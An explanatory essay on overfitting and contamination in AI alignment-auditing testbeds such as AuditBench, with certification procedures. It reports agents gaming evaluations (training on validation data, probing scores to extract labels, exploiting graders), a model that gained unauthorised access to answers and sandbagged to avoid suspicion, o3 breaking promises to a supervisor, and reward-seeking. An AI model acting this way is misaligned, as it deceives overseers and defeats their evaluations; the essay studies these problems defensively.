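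An experiment tested this with three agents, all running on Claude Opus. An explorer tries to build the best model it can, changing its training code and checking its validation score for up to several hundred rounds. Each time it sets a new record, a compressor reads the explorer's notes and code and describes the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A reproducer then trains a new model using this description and the training data. It can't see the explorer's code or the validation data, so anything the explorer learned from its scores can reach the new model only through the description.

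The eight datasets cover census records, gene expression, film reviews, two image-recognition tasks, image generation, language modelling and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. One of the film-review descriptions is just the name of a small published language model and a few training settings.

With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Doubling the length to 64 tokens gave the same total. When the researchers left the description blank on six of the datasets, the reproducer only about matched the explorer's first attempt. This shows that the descriptions contained useful information and that Claude wasn't just rederiving the method from what it already knew.

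On all eight datasets, the explorer's validation scores also stayed close to its scores on a holdout set throughout. This is the more direct evidence that the explorer hadn't overfitted, and the short descriptions help explain why.

They also allow a guarantee for the reproduced model. The counting argument is the same as for one-bit feedback, but it counts possible descriptions instead of possible histories of answers. With at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) descriptions. With n test items and a 5% chance of error, the reproduced model's score differs from its true rate by at most

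ε = √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln 40) / 2n )

For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 6 points with 50,000 test items and 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call it loose because it allows for every possible string of tokens, while real descriptions use a much smaller set of technical terms. The bound also doesn't directly cover the explorer's own model.

In a separate experiment, the explorer received only one-bit feedback. On all eight datasets, its holdout performance matched or slightly exceeded that of an explorer that saw exact scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the guaranteed limits.

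### Making the agents overfit

An explanation of why overfitting is absent is more convincing if it also predicts what happens when overfitting occurs. Bertran and colleagues therefore told explorers that their only goal was to maximise validation accuracy, and let them read the validation examples and labels. On several datasets, the researchers also made the validation set easier to memorise, for example by cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelling some of them.

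The agents soon began training on the validation data. The researchers counted a record as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result, which was true of 38 of the 102 records. They then gave reproducers descriptions of up to 128 tokens and flagged any record that a reproducer missed by more than 5%. This test caught all 38 overfitted records and also flagged 6 of the other 64.

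These are very good detection rates, but the overfitting was unusually blatant. The explorers' main trick was to train on the validation data, which the reproducer didn't have, so it couldn't have copied the trick even from a perfect description. Bertran and colleagues say they weren't trying to imitate every subtle form of overuse. They also didn't test the case that matters most for a small suite, in which an agent searches honestly and sees only its scores on a few dozen test items. In all of their experiments without visible validation data, the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples.

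### Dozens of testbeds instead of thousands

Planted-property suites are tiny by these standards. Roelofs and colleagues suggest about 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that has to withstand reuse. AuditBench's 56 models amount to between 14 and 56 independent tests.

A few Kaggle competitions did have large gaps between public and private scores. Of the five with the largest gaps in accuracy, one had a non-random split and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One of those four had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. AuditBench has a similar structure, with several models for each behaviour. Roelofs and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to adaptive overfitting, since small tests are noisy and the gaps shrank among the best entries. But the reassuring results came from large tests, so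 they are weak evidence about small ones.

Restricting feedback doesn't fully prevent overfitting either. The Ladder inspired one-bit feedback, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that can lead to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

AIRA2's procedure would also be hard to copy. A tenth of AuditBench is five or six models, or one or two behaviours if all versions of a behaviour have to stay together. That is too few to guide a search or choose a winner.

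The compression argument is even weaker on a small suite. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry about 16.6 bits, so a 32-token description can carry about 530 bits. The labels of 5,000 images in ten categories take about 16,600 bits, so the description can hold only a small part of that answer key. But recording which of 14 behaviours each of 56 models has takes only about 213 bits, so a description of the same length could in principle hold the whole answer key twice. For 56 test items, the formula above gives a half-width of 185 points, so it guarantees nothing.

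A fixed list of ten behaviours is enough to be right about 71% of AuditBench's models. Even without an efficient code, the list would take up only roughly 32 tokens, at two or three words per behaviour. If a developer's tuned agent had reached 71% by memorising that list, a fresh agent could copy it and pass the reproduction test.

### Tricks that are short enough to survive

Adding more testbeds would make it harder to fit the answers into a short description, but it wouldn't remove tricks that are already short. One such trick is to start every audit with text completion, which can work on any number of document-trained models and still fail on conversation-trained ones. One-bit feedback would be enough for an agent to discover this. The instruction "use text completion, since the property was planted with documents" is well under 32 tokens, so a fresh agent could follow it and get the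 same high score.

Bertran and colleagues' test detects methods that depend on particular examples, whereas this one depends on how the designers made all of the examples.

AuditBench's results show how easily a held-out test could miss a method's failure to generalise. Sheshadri and colleagues report that scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised secrecy training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. A developer who tuned an agent on the supervised group and held out the KTO group would see a drop of only four points and might conclude that the method generalises, even though it barely helps on conversation-trained models with KTO.

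The ImageNet result is somewhat encouraging because the models kept their ranking even though their scores fell. If the same were true of auditing methods, a developer could at least trust the suite to identify the better of two agents. But changing how the targets are built can reverse the ranking of auditing methods. This table gives the average effect of five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, compared with chat alone.

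| How the designers planted and hid the behaviour | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Documents, supervised secrecy training | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, supervised secrecy training | Almost none |
| Documents, KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, KTO | −3.8 points |

A developer would adopt these tools if they had only the first group and reject them if they had only the last. The new ImageNet photographs came from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, so the two sets differed much less than these groups do. A natural fault could differ from all four groups.

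A short description is still useful because a person can read it. Someone who reads "use text completion, since the property was planted with documents" can see that the method relies on how the testbeds were made. The reproduction test works less well if the developer has trained the agent's weights. A fresh copy of the untrained model might then fail to match the trained agent either because training taught the agent the answers or because it taught the agent a skill that nobody can describe in 32 tokens. The test can't distinguish between these cases, even though the second would be a good result.

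### When is reuse fairly safe?

A developer or agent can make hundreds of attempts at a test without much risk of overfitting when the test has thousands of independent items, an outside program scores every attempt in the same way, and the developer or agent learns little from the test except its scores. The answers must also be unavailable elsewhere, and the finished method must be used on cases from the same source as the test. Most large Kaggle competitions come close to meeting these conditions, as do Bertran and colleagues' main experiments.

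A small planted-property suite can still support a few decisions that depend on large differences between tools. Suppose a tool's benefit varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of its average benefit over 14 behaviours is then about 8 points. A single comparison planned in advance could detect an advantage as large as the 22.5 points that scaffolded text completion has over chat alone, but not one of 5 points. Even that result would apply only to targets built like those in the suite.

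Reuse is much riskier when a developer makes dozens of small changes to an agent, reads the transcripts after each run, and keeps whatever raises the score on a few dozen testbeds. It is riskier still if one method produced all the testbeds and the developer uses the score to certify the agent for work on natural faults.

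## What happens when a suite enters an agent's training?

In most of the experiments so far, the agents' weights stayed fixed while the agents or their developers looked at scores. A suite can also change the weights, either by accident, when text about the suite ends up in a later model's training data, or on purpose, when a developer rewards an agent for solving the testbeds.

### How a published suite reaches later models

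Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers who build a suite usually add to that text by publishing their work so that others can check it.

Suppose the makers of the Corvex model release it with a paper and the 5,000 conversations they used to train it. A program that collects text from the web can pick up the conversations, which are full of praise for Corvex kettles, and the paper, whose abstract states the bias. It gets nothing useful from the model, which is a file of numbers. Other people then run the model and post transcripts, code that detects the bias, and forum threads about which tools worked. A new model trained on this text a year later could name Corvex without asking the target any questions.

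Material from real suites is also public. Shenoy and colleagues released their add-on, planted models and training data, and Wen and colleagues released their datasets and the environment their agents worked in. Replications spread such material further. For example, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, links to its code, trained models, training documents and every test output.

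An agent with web access can look up answers during a test, even if it didn't learn them in advance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, for example, downloaded a dataset's public repository during a task and built a table of the answers. Testers can turn off web search, but reading the literature is part of a researcher's job, so the test would then leave out some of what it is meant to measure.

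Agents can also extract test content from the scoring system. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the nonprofit METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

### Research logs as training data

Wen and colleagues want future agents to train on the logs of earlier ones. Such logs could teach real skill because they record every failed idea, including the promising ones that scientists usually leave unpublished. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because the training run becomes unstable. An agent that reads the training records can spot the cause, fix the settings and try again, while a simple search program might abandon the whole approach.

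But the logs from their experiment would also contain the agents' hacks. An agent could find the correct label for a test example by submitting its predictions twice, changing only its answer to that example, and seeing which version scored higher. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. A model trained on those logs could use the trick from the start on any test that returns exact scores. A laboratory could remove the runs it had disqualified, but hacks that nobody had recognised would stay in the logs.

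Lessons that an agent learns without cheating can also mislead it. Wen and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that learned from the logs to avoid reinforcement learning would waste fewer attempts on the same testbed, so its score would probably rise. But it would neglect a method that might work well on the larger models developers care about. A monitor looking for cheating would have no reason to flag this, because the lesson was true of the models in the logs.

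The problem gets worse if a developer keeps only the logs of the highest-scoring runs. Runs that used an undetected trick will be overrepresented among those logs, so the trick will appear more often in the next agent's training data than it did in the original experiment.

### Looking for contamination

One way to detect contamination is to build new testbeds that match the old ones as closely as possible and compare the agent's scores. Suppose an agent finds the planted behaviour in 80% of 56 old models and 65% of 56 new ones. If all the models are independent tests, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, about 7% of the time. If each set amounts to only 14 independent tests, the standard error is about 17 points, and the gap is very weak evidence of contamination.

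Even a clear gap could mean that the new testbeds are harder, as the new ImageNet photographs seem to have been. Testing another agent that can't have seen either set helps check this. If its score also drops by 15 points, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

Deliberately training on a suite can produce a large gap between performance on that suite and performance on other models. Boëlle and colleagues' introspector nearly memorised its training models but did poorly on AuditBench. The AuditBench models also differed from the training models in other ways, so memorisation may explain only part of that gap.

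A tester can also check for exposure by comparing agents whose training data end before the suite's publication with agents whose data end later. A jump in scores on this suite, without a similar jump on other tests, would suggest exposure. But newer models are often better researchers, and an agent that searches the web can find material published after its training. The check works better if a suite keeps adding testbeds, because the tester can then compare the same agent's results on testbeds published before and after its training cut-off.

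Some publishers put a canary string, a long random code, in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. An outsider can check whether a finished model saw the code in training by giving it the first half and asking for the rest, which a model is very unlikely to guess. However, people who summarise a suite in a forum post rarely copy the code, so a model could learn every answer without seeing the canary.

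Testers can also look for memorisation directly. They might give the model the opening of a test document and see whether it continues the text word for word, or ask it to list a suite's planted behaviours. Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent's underlying model had memorised at least one published analysis. But a model may have learned the answers without the exact wording, and it may not reveal them when asked. A denial is weak evidence, because models can learn not to confess, as AuditBench's own targets did.

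An agent might also hide its knowledge on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that did this on an exposed suite would shrink the score gap that testers look for between old and new testbeds.

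### Knowing about the suite without knowing the answers

An agent can benefit from knowing about a suite even if it has memorised none of the answers. Anyone who reads about AuditBench learns that every target has a planted behaviour, that the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and that text completion works well on document-trained models. A later agent that had learned this in training would start with a strategy suited to the suite, even if no developer had tuned the agent for it. New testbeds built in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because the knowledge would help just as much on them.

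Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented articles, memos and textbooks about a grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information. Many of the models still changed their behaviour to suit the grader.

This took about 4,600 documents for each description of a preference, and the researchers left out ordinary text so that the new information would stand out. Even then, the models sometimes failed to use the new information in complex tasks, although they could recall it when asked directly. A few papers and forum threads would probably have a weaker effect, unless the agent could look them up during the test.

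### What a reward strengthens

Deliberate training on a suite usually means reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each testbed many times and the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the reward depends only on the final report, it doesn't distinguish the steps that led to a correct report from those that merely happened along the way, so training reinforces both.

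The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a way to calculate the effect. If training copied each attempt in proportion to its reward, then

change in a habit's frequency = Cov(reward, habit) / average reward

Here habit is 1 for an attempt that shows the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities vary together. The full equation has another term for changes that don't come from selection.

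Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and starts 50 of them with text completion. Thirty of those 50 succeed, compared with 10 of the other 50. The average reward is 0.4, and the covariance between the habit and reward is 0.3 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.1. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives 0.25, so the habit's frequency rises from 50% to 75%. Real training algorithms change the frequency in the same direction, but by less at each step.

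*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning on language models. In a controlled setting with a fixed reward rule, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that never appeared in an attempt could not spread.

An agent could reach the right answer about the Corvex model by testing several hypotheses and dropping the ones that fail. It could also recognise how the designers built the model and use a tool that exposes models built that way. Or it could guess what the scorer is likely to credit. A commercial bias would be a sensible guess, because a tester needs a flaw that is easy to describe and check. All three approaches earn the same reward, but only the habit of testing hypotheses would help much with a fault that arose naturally.

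How fast a habit spreads depends on how often the agent already uses it and how much it raises the success rate on the suite. If one procedure produced all the testbeds, the agent could earn more reward by recognising that procedure's output than by investigating carefully, which takes longer and sometimes fails. Luck early in training also affects which habits spread. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first.

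### From planted cases to unfamiliar ones

In the experiments closest to training an investigator on planted properties, researchers trained tools that read other models, mainly by showing the tools correct answers. Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of categories of planted behaviour used to train their add-on. Their base model was Qwen3-14B, which is much smaller than the one they used with their investigator agent.

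With one category, the add-on correctly described 20.5% of unseen behaviours of the kinds it had trained on, rising to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, whose models differ in both behaviour and construction, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving. A developer who tested the seven-category version only on new behaviours of familiar kinds would have seen a success rate about six times the AuditBench rate.

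Training also seems to have biased what the add-on reports. In tests with the larger Llama model, adding a category of harmless behaviours to the training lowered the add-on's average success rate on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made it less likely to report a harmful behaviour. It also tended to report behaviours from its training set in models that didn't have them.

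The researchers also planted two AuditBench behaviours in the model either before or after the add-on's training. The add-on described them in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were planted afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when they were planted beforehand. This matters for natural faults, which a model may already have before anyone trains a tool on it.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an activation oracle without using any planted models. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Its training used activations from ordinary models reading ordinary text. The oracle had to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, classify statements, and predict the words before or after a passage from the activations alone.

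The researchers then tested the oracle on models with planted secrets, which were very different from anything in its training. In one test, 20 models each gave clues to a secret word they had learned never to say. The oracle got the word right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool that read a model's internal activity. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best such tool. A simpler method that only prompted the target model beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

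More varied training generally helped. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test did best with all three kinds of training task. When the number of examples was fixed at 400,000, adding the word-prediction task still improved most results, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data.

These results are better evidence of a general ability to read models than a high score on familiar planted cases would be. The oracle never trained on planted models, so it can't have learned the traces of a construction method from them. But it often guesses wrongly and can't signal uncertainty, and the changes in its test models were simpler than those a real training process would produce. It also only answers questions about activations, so the results don't show whether an agent that plans its own experiments would generalise as well.

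### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, which they define as a model acting on what it believes its grader rewards. This habit could carry over to almost any suite. It is hard to observe when the grader rewards what users want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same way as one that serves its users.

To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write some Python code, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

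grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. Describing both the grader and the users was important because a model that learned only about the grader might treat users as wanting the same thing.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap grew as training went on. The gaps in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users versus OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

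The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents swapped those preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The version from early in training did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

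The researchers also examined models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, although the invented documents didn't mention its particular exploits. For a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards.

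The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, o3, mostly on short programming tasks, and on some tests the increase was small or uncertain. vigji tried and failed to reproduce the increase with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that failing to find reward-seeking in a new model may only mean that the set-up was poor. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning usually increases reward-seeking or o3's training was unusual.

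None of these models had trained as a research agent on alignment testbeds. But an agent trained on a planted-property suite would also have an automated scorer and many chances to learn what earns credit. On the Corvex testbed, a reward-seeking agent has good reason to look for the planted behaviour. A real audit has no answer key, and the agent may do better by writing whatever its readers are most likely to accept. If they expect a clean result, it might leave out an awkward finding.

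### Does a more varied suite solve the problem?

Training on testbeds from many sources should reduce how much an agent gains by recognising any one source. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If one procedure produces all the testbeds, a trick for recognising them can raise the agent's score in all 10,000. If 20 procedures contribute equally, each such trick can help in only 500. But learning what the scorer rewards could still help in every attempt.

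*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to win out. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. Testing such hypotheses on real models requires measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for doing this.

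If the hypothesis is right, it limits what a developer can conclude when a trained agent does well on many suites. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent succeeds by investigating, a 40% chance that it relies on traces of one construction method, and a 10% chance that it relies on guessing what scorers credit. On each new suite, an agent that investigates or guesses has an 80% chance of passing, and one that relies on traces has a 20% chance. If the agent passes five new suites, the probability that it relies on traces falls below 0.1%. But investigation is still only five times as likely as guessing, as it was before the tests, and passing more suites of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio.

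These numbers apply when a guesser does as well as an investigator, and designers can make that much less likely. Careful investigation works across environments, so varied training should strengthen it too. If the planted behaviours are hard to predict, some targets have no planted behaviour, and false reports lose points, guessing what a tester would plant will earn little, and the agent will have to investigate to get a high score.

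An agent could still investigate well only because it expects to be graded. Its scores would then be good evidence of ability but weak evidence that it would try as hard, or report honestly, when nobody could check the answer. Højmark and colleagues argue that wider training may not fix this, because a reward-seeking agent that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets the full reward. They suggest tracking the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise could be an early warning. Their method may be harder to use on research agents, whose tasks are longer and more complex than the ones they tested.

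Developers could also try to stop an agent from learning the tricks that their monitors can detect. Penalising those tricks may teach the agent to use versions that the monitors miss. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct what a model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also remove cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some cases, and a monitor built to catch cheating would probably not flag an agent for starting every audit with text completion.

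## How should held-out testbeds be chosen and guarded?

A held-out testbed is one that the tester keeps away from everyone and everything that builds, selects or trains the agent. Secrecy alone doesn't make it a good test. For example, if a laboratory retrained the Corvex model and kept the new copy secret for a year, an agent that remembered Corvex would still pass the test.

### Degrees of distance

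Suppose the practice suite consists of Llama models, including the Corvex model, that learned their behaviours from synthetic documents. Each row of this table describes a test one step further from that suite.

| What is new | Example | A trick it would expose | A trick that would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | Another Llama model trained on new documents to favour Corvex | Remembering oddities of the first Corvex model | Submitting a memorised list of behaviours |
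| The behaviour | A Llama model trained on documents to invent citations | The memorised list | Starting every audit with text completion |
| The construction method | A Llama model that learned to invent citations from conversations | Relying on text completion | Using tool settings that suit only Llama |
| The base model | A Qwen model that learned to invent citations from conversations | The Llama settings | Always reporting ten faults |
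| The team | Another laboratory's suite, with some harmless models and a penalty for false reports | Always reporting ten faults | Guessing what testers like to plant |
| The origin of the fault | The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users | Relying on signs of planting | Remembering news reports about the fault |

A new copy of a testbed model may hardly differ from the original. Szablewski and colleagues retrained some of their models twice with the same data in a different order, and in almost every case their interpretability tools did about as well as before. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes recreating four of AuditBench's behaviours by training models on its synthetic documents. An agent that had memorised AuditBench's list of behaviours would do well on those models even if nobody had ever tested it on them.

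A testbed with new behaviours can also be easy if everything else stays the same. In one experiment, Boëlle and colleagues used 4,660 small models that acted like fans of some topic, such as Star Wars, whenever a prompt began with a trigger phrase. Even an introspector trained without their improvements scored close to the maximum on 100 topics it had never seen. Such an introspector did far worse on AuditBench, whose models were constructed differently, but the base models and grading also differed, so the drop can't all be attributed to the change in construction.

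It is safer to withhold a whole family of related behaviours than a single one. If the practice suite includes a model that favours Corvex, a held-out model that favours a particular airline tests little that is new. *MechAudit-40* (2026) applies this idea to a detector for attacks on language models. The detector caught 81.1% of attacks when its training left out only the kind of attack under test, and 78.1% when it left out all five kinds in the same category. The small drop suggests that the detector didn't rely much on having seen similar attacks.

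Changing how the models are built can make a bigger difference. Szablewski and colleagues used their planted models as teachers, training a clean model from a different family to imitate a teacher's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. This may be because the students learned the quirk from ordinary-sounding answers and never saw the oddly written material used to train their teachers. The researchers recommend distilled models as an easy way to get hard test cases. They also found that changing the source of the training data could alter how well the tools worked, even when the quirk, its strength and the training method stayed the same.

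The effect of a new base model is harder to predict. When Szablewski and colleagues moved their quirks from OLMo to Gemma, the ranking of training methods by how easy the quirk was to detect stayed similar for the preference for Italian food but changed considerably for the false baking facts. AuditBench already includes Qwen models that could be used for this kind of test, but their designers trained them on the same data as the Llama models, so asking about PRISM-4 could still help an agent.

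A suite from another team usually differs in several ways, including the scoring, but teams borrow from each other. AuditBench's idea of training on documents came from the auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, and Marks worked on both. A tester should find out how a second suite was built before treating it as independent.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) suggests testing agents on faults that nobody planted, using released models and treating the problems users found, such as reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and flattery in GPT-4o, as the answer key. The key would be incomplete, so the scorer couldn't tell a false alarm from a real fault that users had missed. A recent agent may also know about these famous faults from its training data. A laboratory could avoid this second problem by testing agents on a fault that it has found in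 its own model and not yet published. The failures that Chen and colleagues studied also arose naturally, but their agents knew which failure to fix and didn't have to find it.

For certification, a tester should go as far down the table as possible while still able to grade the reports. The change also has to break whatever the shortcut depends on. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, new and harder test problems didn't expose the shortcuts, because the problems still contained the patterns the shortcuts relied on.

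### A game that each team could play once

The auditing game of Marks, Treutlein and colleagues is a good example of a single-use test. Its target had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers trained the target. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. They held a few biases out of this later training to check whether the target had learned a general objective or only a list of habits.

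Four teams investigated the target without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The result is encouraging but very imprecise. If these were a random sample of similar teams, it would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The same teams couldn't play the game again to produce a more precise figure. Marks points out that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and that testing it is relatively easy. A team that already knew about the reward models would skip the difficult part. New teams would need to be both expert and unaware of the answer, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough of them for meaningful statistics. Marks also estimates that the target took 8 to 12 months of staff time to build, or two to three months for each team's result, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3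 months in total.

A later game had stricter rules. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. A referee enforced the rules. The teams played a practice game first, partly to check whether information leaked between them. In the main game, the investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and they didn't learn their results between phases. Anyone who thought they had seen forbidden information had to say so.

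Three of the five models were harmless, so the investigators couldn't win by suspecting everything. They had to rate each guilty model at least 90% likely to be guilty, rate each harmless one no more than 50% likely, and support every accusation with evidence the referee found clear enough. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the 90% requirement. Anyone who writes a pass rule should expect this distortion and collect honest probabilities separately if they need them.

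After learning the answers, the researchers tried more methods on the same models, and some looked promising. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won with those methods. In a blind game with a time limit, a team has to choose its methods and settings without knowing which will work.

### What can the old target still certify?

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the Marks target to its investigator agent. Fresh copies of the agent could repeat the game, but the researchers knew the answer and had used this target to develop the agent. A developer who knows that a target sabotages its successor's training, for example, might unintentionally write a prompt that steers the agent towards looking for sabotage. Marks calls using the target this way "obviously a massive no-no", but notes that the effect may be smaller than it sounds.

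The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents is a sensible remedy, and it more than tripled the success rate. It could also help on other targets, but the researchers measured this gain on the target they were using to improve the agent, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over.

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. They used the original documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The replica was harder to question. Getting the original to write the user's messages had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to describe the assistant in the third person had done so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the replica, so an agent's score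 on it isn't comparable with its score on the original.

Other researchers soon used the replica. Shenoy and colleagues found that it disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with their add-on and two without it. However, it never disclosed that it was trying to maximise the reward model's score, which was the main thing the human teams had to find. *Did you lie?* (2026) lists 22 yes-or-no questions for the replica, including whether it was trained to exploit the biases of reward models. A future agent that has read this list won't need to come up with that hypothesis itself.

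The target is now of little use for certifying that a recent agent can discover an unknown objective, since the answer and the training documents are public. A failure is still informative, because an agent that can't identify one of the best-known hidden objectives in the field probably isn't ready to audit a new model alone. Developers can also use the replica to check that an update hasn't broken an agent that used to succeed.

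A testbed may also remain useful for comparing tools after its answer is known. Fabien Roger, commenting on Marks's essay, argued that the methods that work on a given target often work so well that people who know the answer can see this, provided they try not to cheat. As Roger understood it, the blind teams' results had brought no big surprises about which tools were better. This argument is reasonable for large differences but less convincing for a tool that raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, though Roger considered such a gain much less important.

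### How a hidden set wears out

A held-out set can lose its value even if developers never see the testbeds. Suppose a laboratory has 30 hidden targets and tells its developers only how many faults their agent found. The first version finds 14. The developers add a tool, and the next version finds 17, so they keep the tool. They shorten the prompt, the score drops to 15, and they restore the old prompt. After 20 rounds, they still know nothing about any particular target, but they have chosen the agent's prompt and tools because they worked on these 30, so they have in effect used the hidden set as a practice set with less detailed feedback.

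Held-out scores also become less reliable when a laboratory uses them to choose an underlying model or to drop an agent, because the options that remain scored well partly by luck. If the laboratory reports only its final score, outsiders cannot judge how much of this selection took place.

In one small example, Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on held-out models from Taylor and colleagues' game. They found that including a category of sandbagging models in the training improved the results on this test, and they used a version that included it. The test results therefore influenced which version they reported, even though the add-on wasn't trained on the test models. A similar problem arose when results on Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks influenced the choice of methods for larger models.

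### A procedure for testing and certification

With separate sets of testbeds, developers can learn freely from one set without overfitting to the others. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the data for their Kaggle agent in much the same way. The limits in this table are only examples.

| Set | Contents | What the developers learn | Looks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Published suites and retired testbeds | Everything, including transcripts | Unlimited |
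| Selection | Unpublished testbeds with different behaviours | Whether a new version beat the best so far | 20 |
| Certification | Testbeds from another team, built by methods absent from the other sets | Pass or fail | 3 |

The tester should keep testbeds from the same family in the same set, since a Corvex model in the practice set would reveal what to expect from a second Corvex model in the certification set. Developers should fix the most common failures on the practice set before they use one of their limited evaluations on either of the other two sets.

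Before the first look at the certification set, the developers and the tester should write down which model, prompt and tools they are testing, how many times the agent will run, and how they will handle crashed runs. They should also define what counts as a correct report, and set a pass mark and a maximum number of false alarms on harmless models. They should also state what a pass allows. For example, it might allow the agent to audit internal models while a person reads every report, but not to approve a model for release.

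The pass mark should rise with the number of versions a laboratory can submit. Suppose the certification set has 30 independent targets with planted faults, and the laboratory doesn't want to certify an agent that would find only 60% of such faults. With a pass mark of 21, this agent would pass about 18% of the time. Raising the mark to 23 cuts that to about 4%. But if the laboratory can submit three versions, each no better than this agent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 13%. The mark has to rise to 24 to bring that chance back to about 5%.

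This calculation holds even if the developers change the agent after each failure, as long as they learn only whether it passed and stop when it does. The results before a third look are always two failures, so they can't favour one third version over another. If the developers also saw the scores, the calculation would no longer apply.

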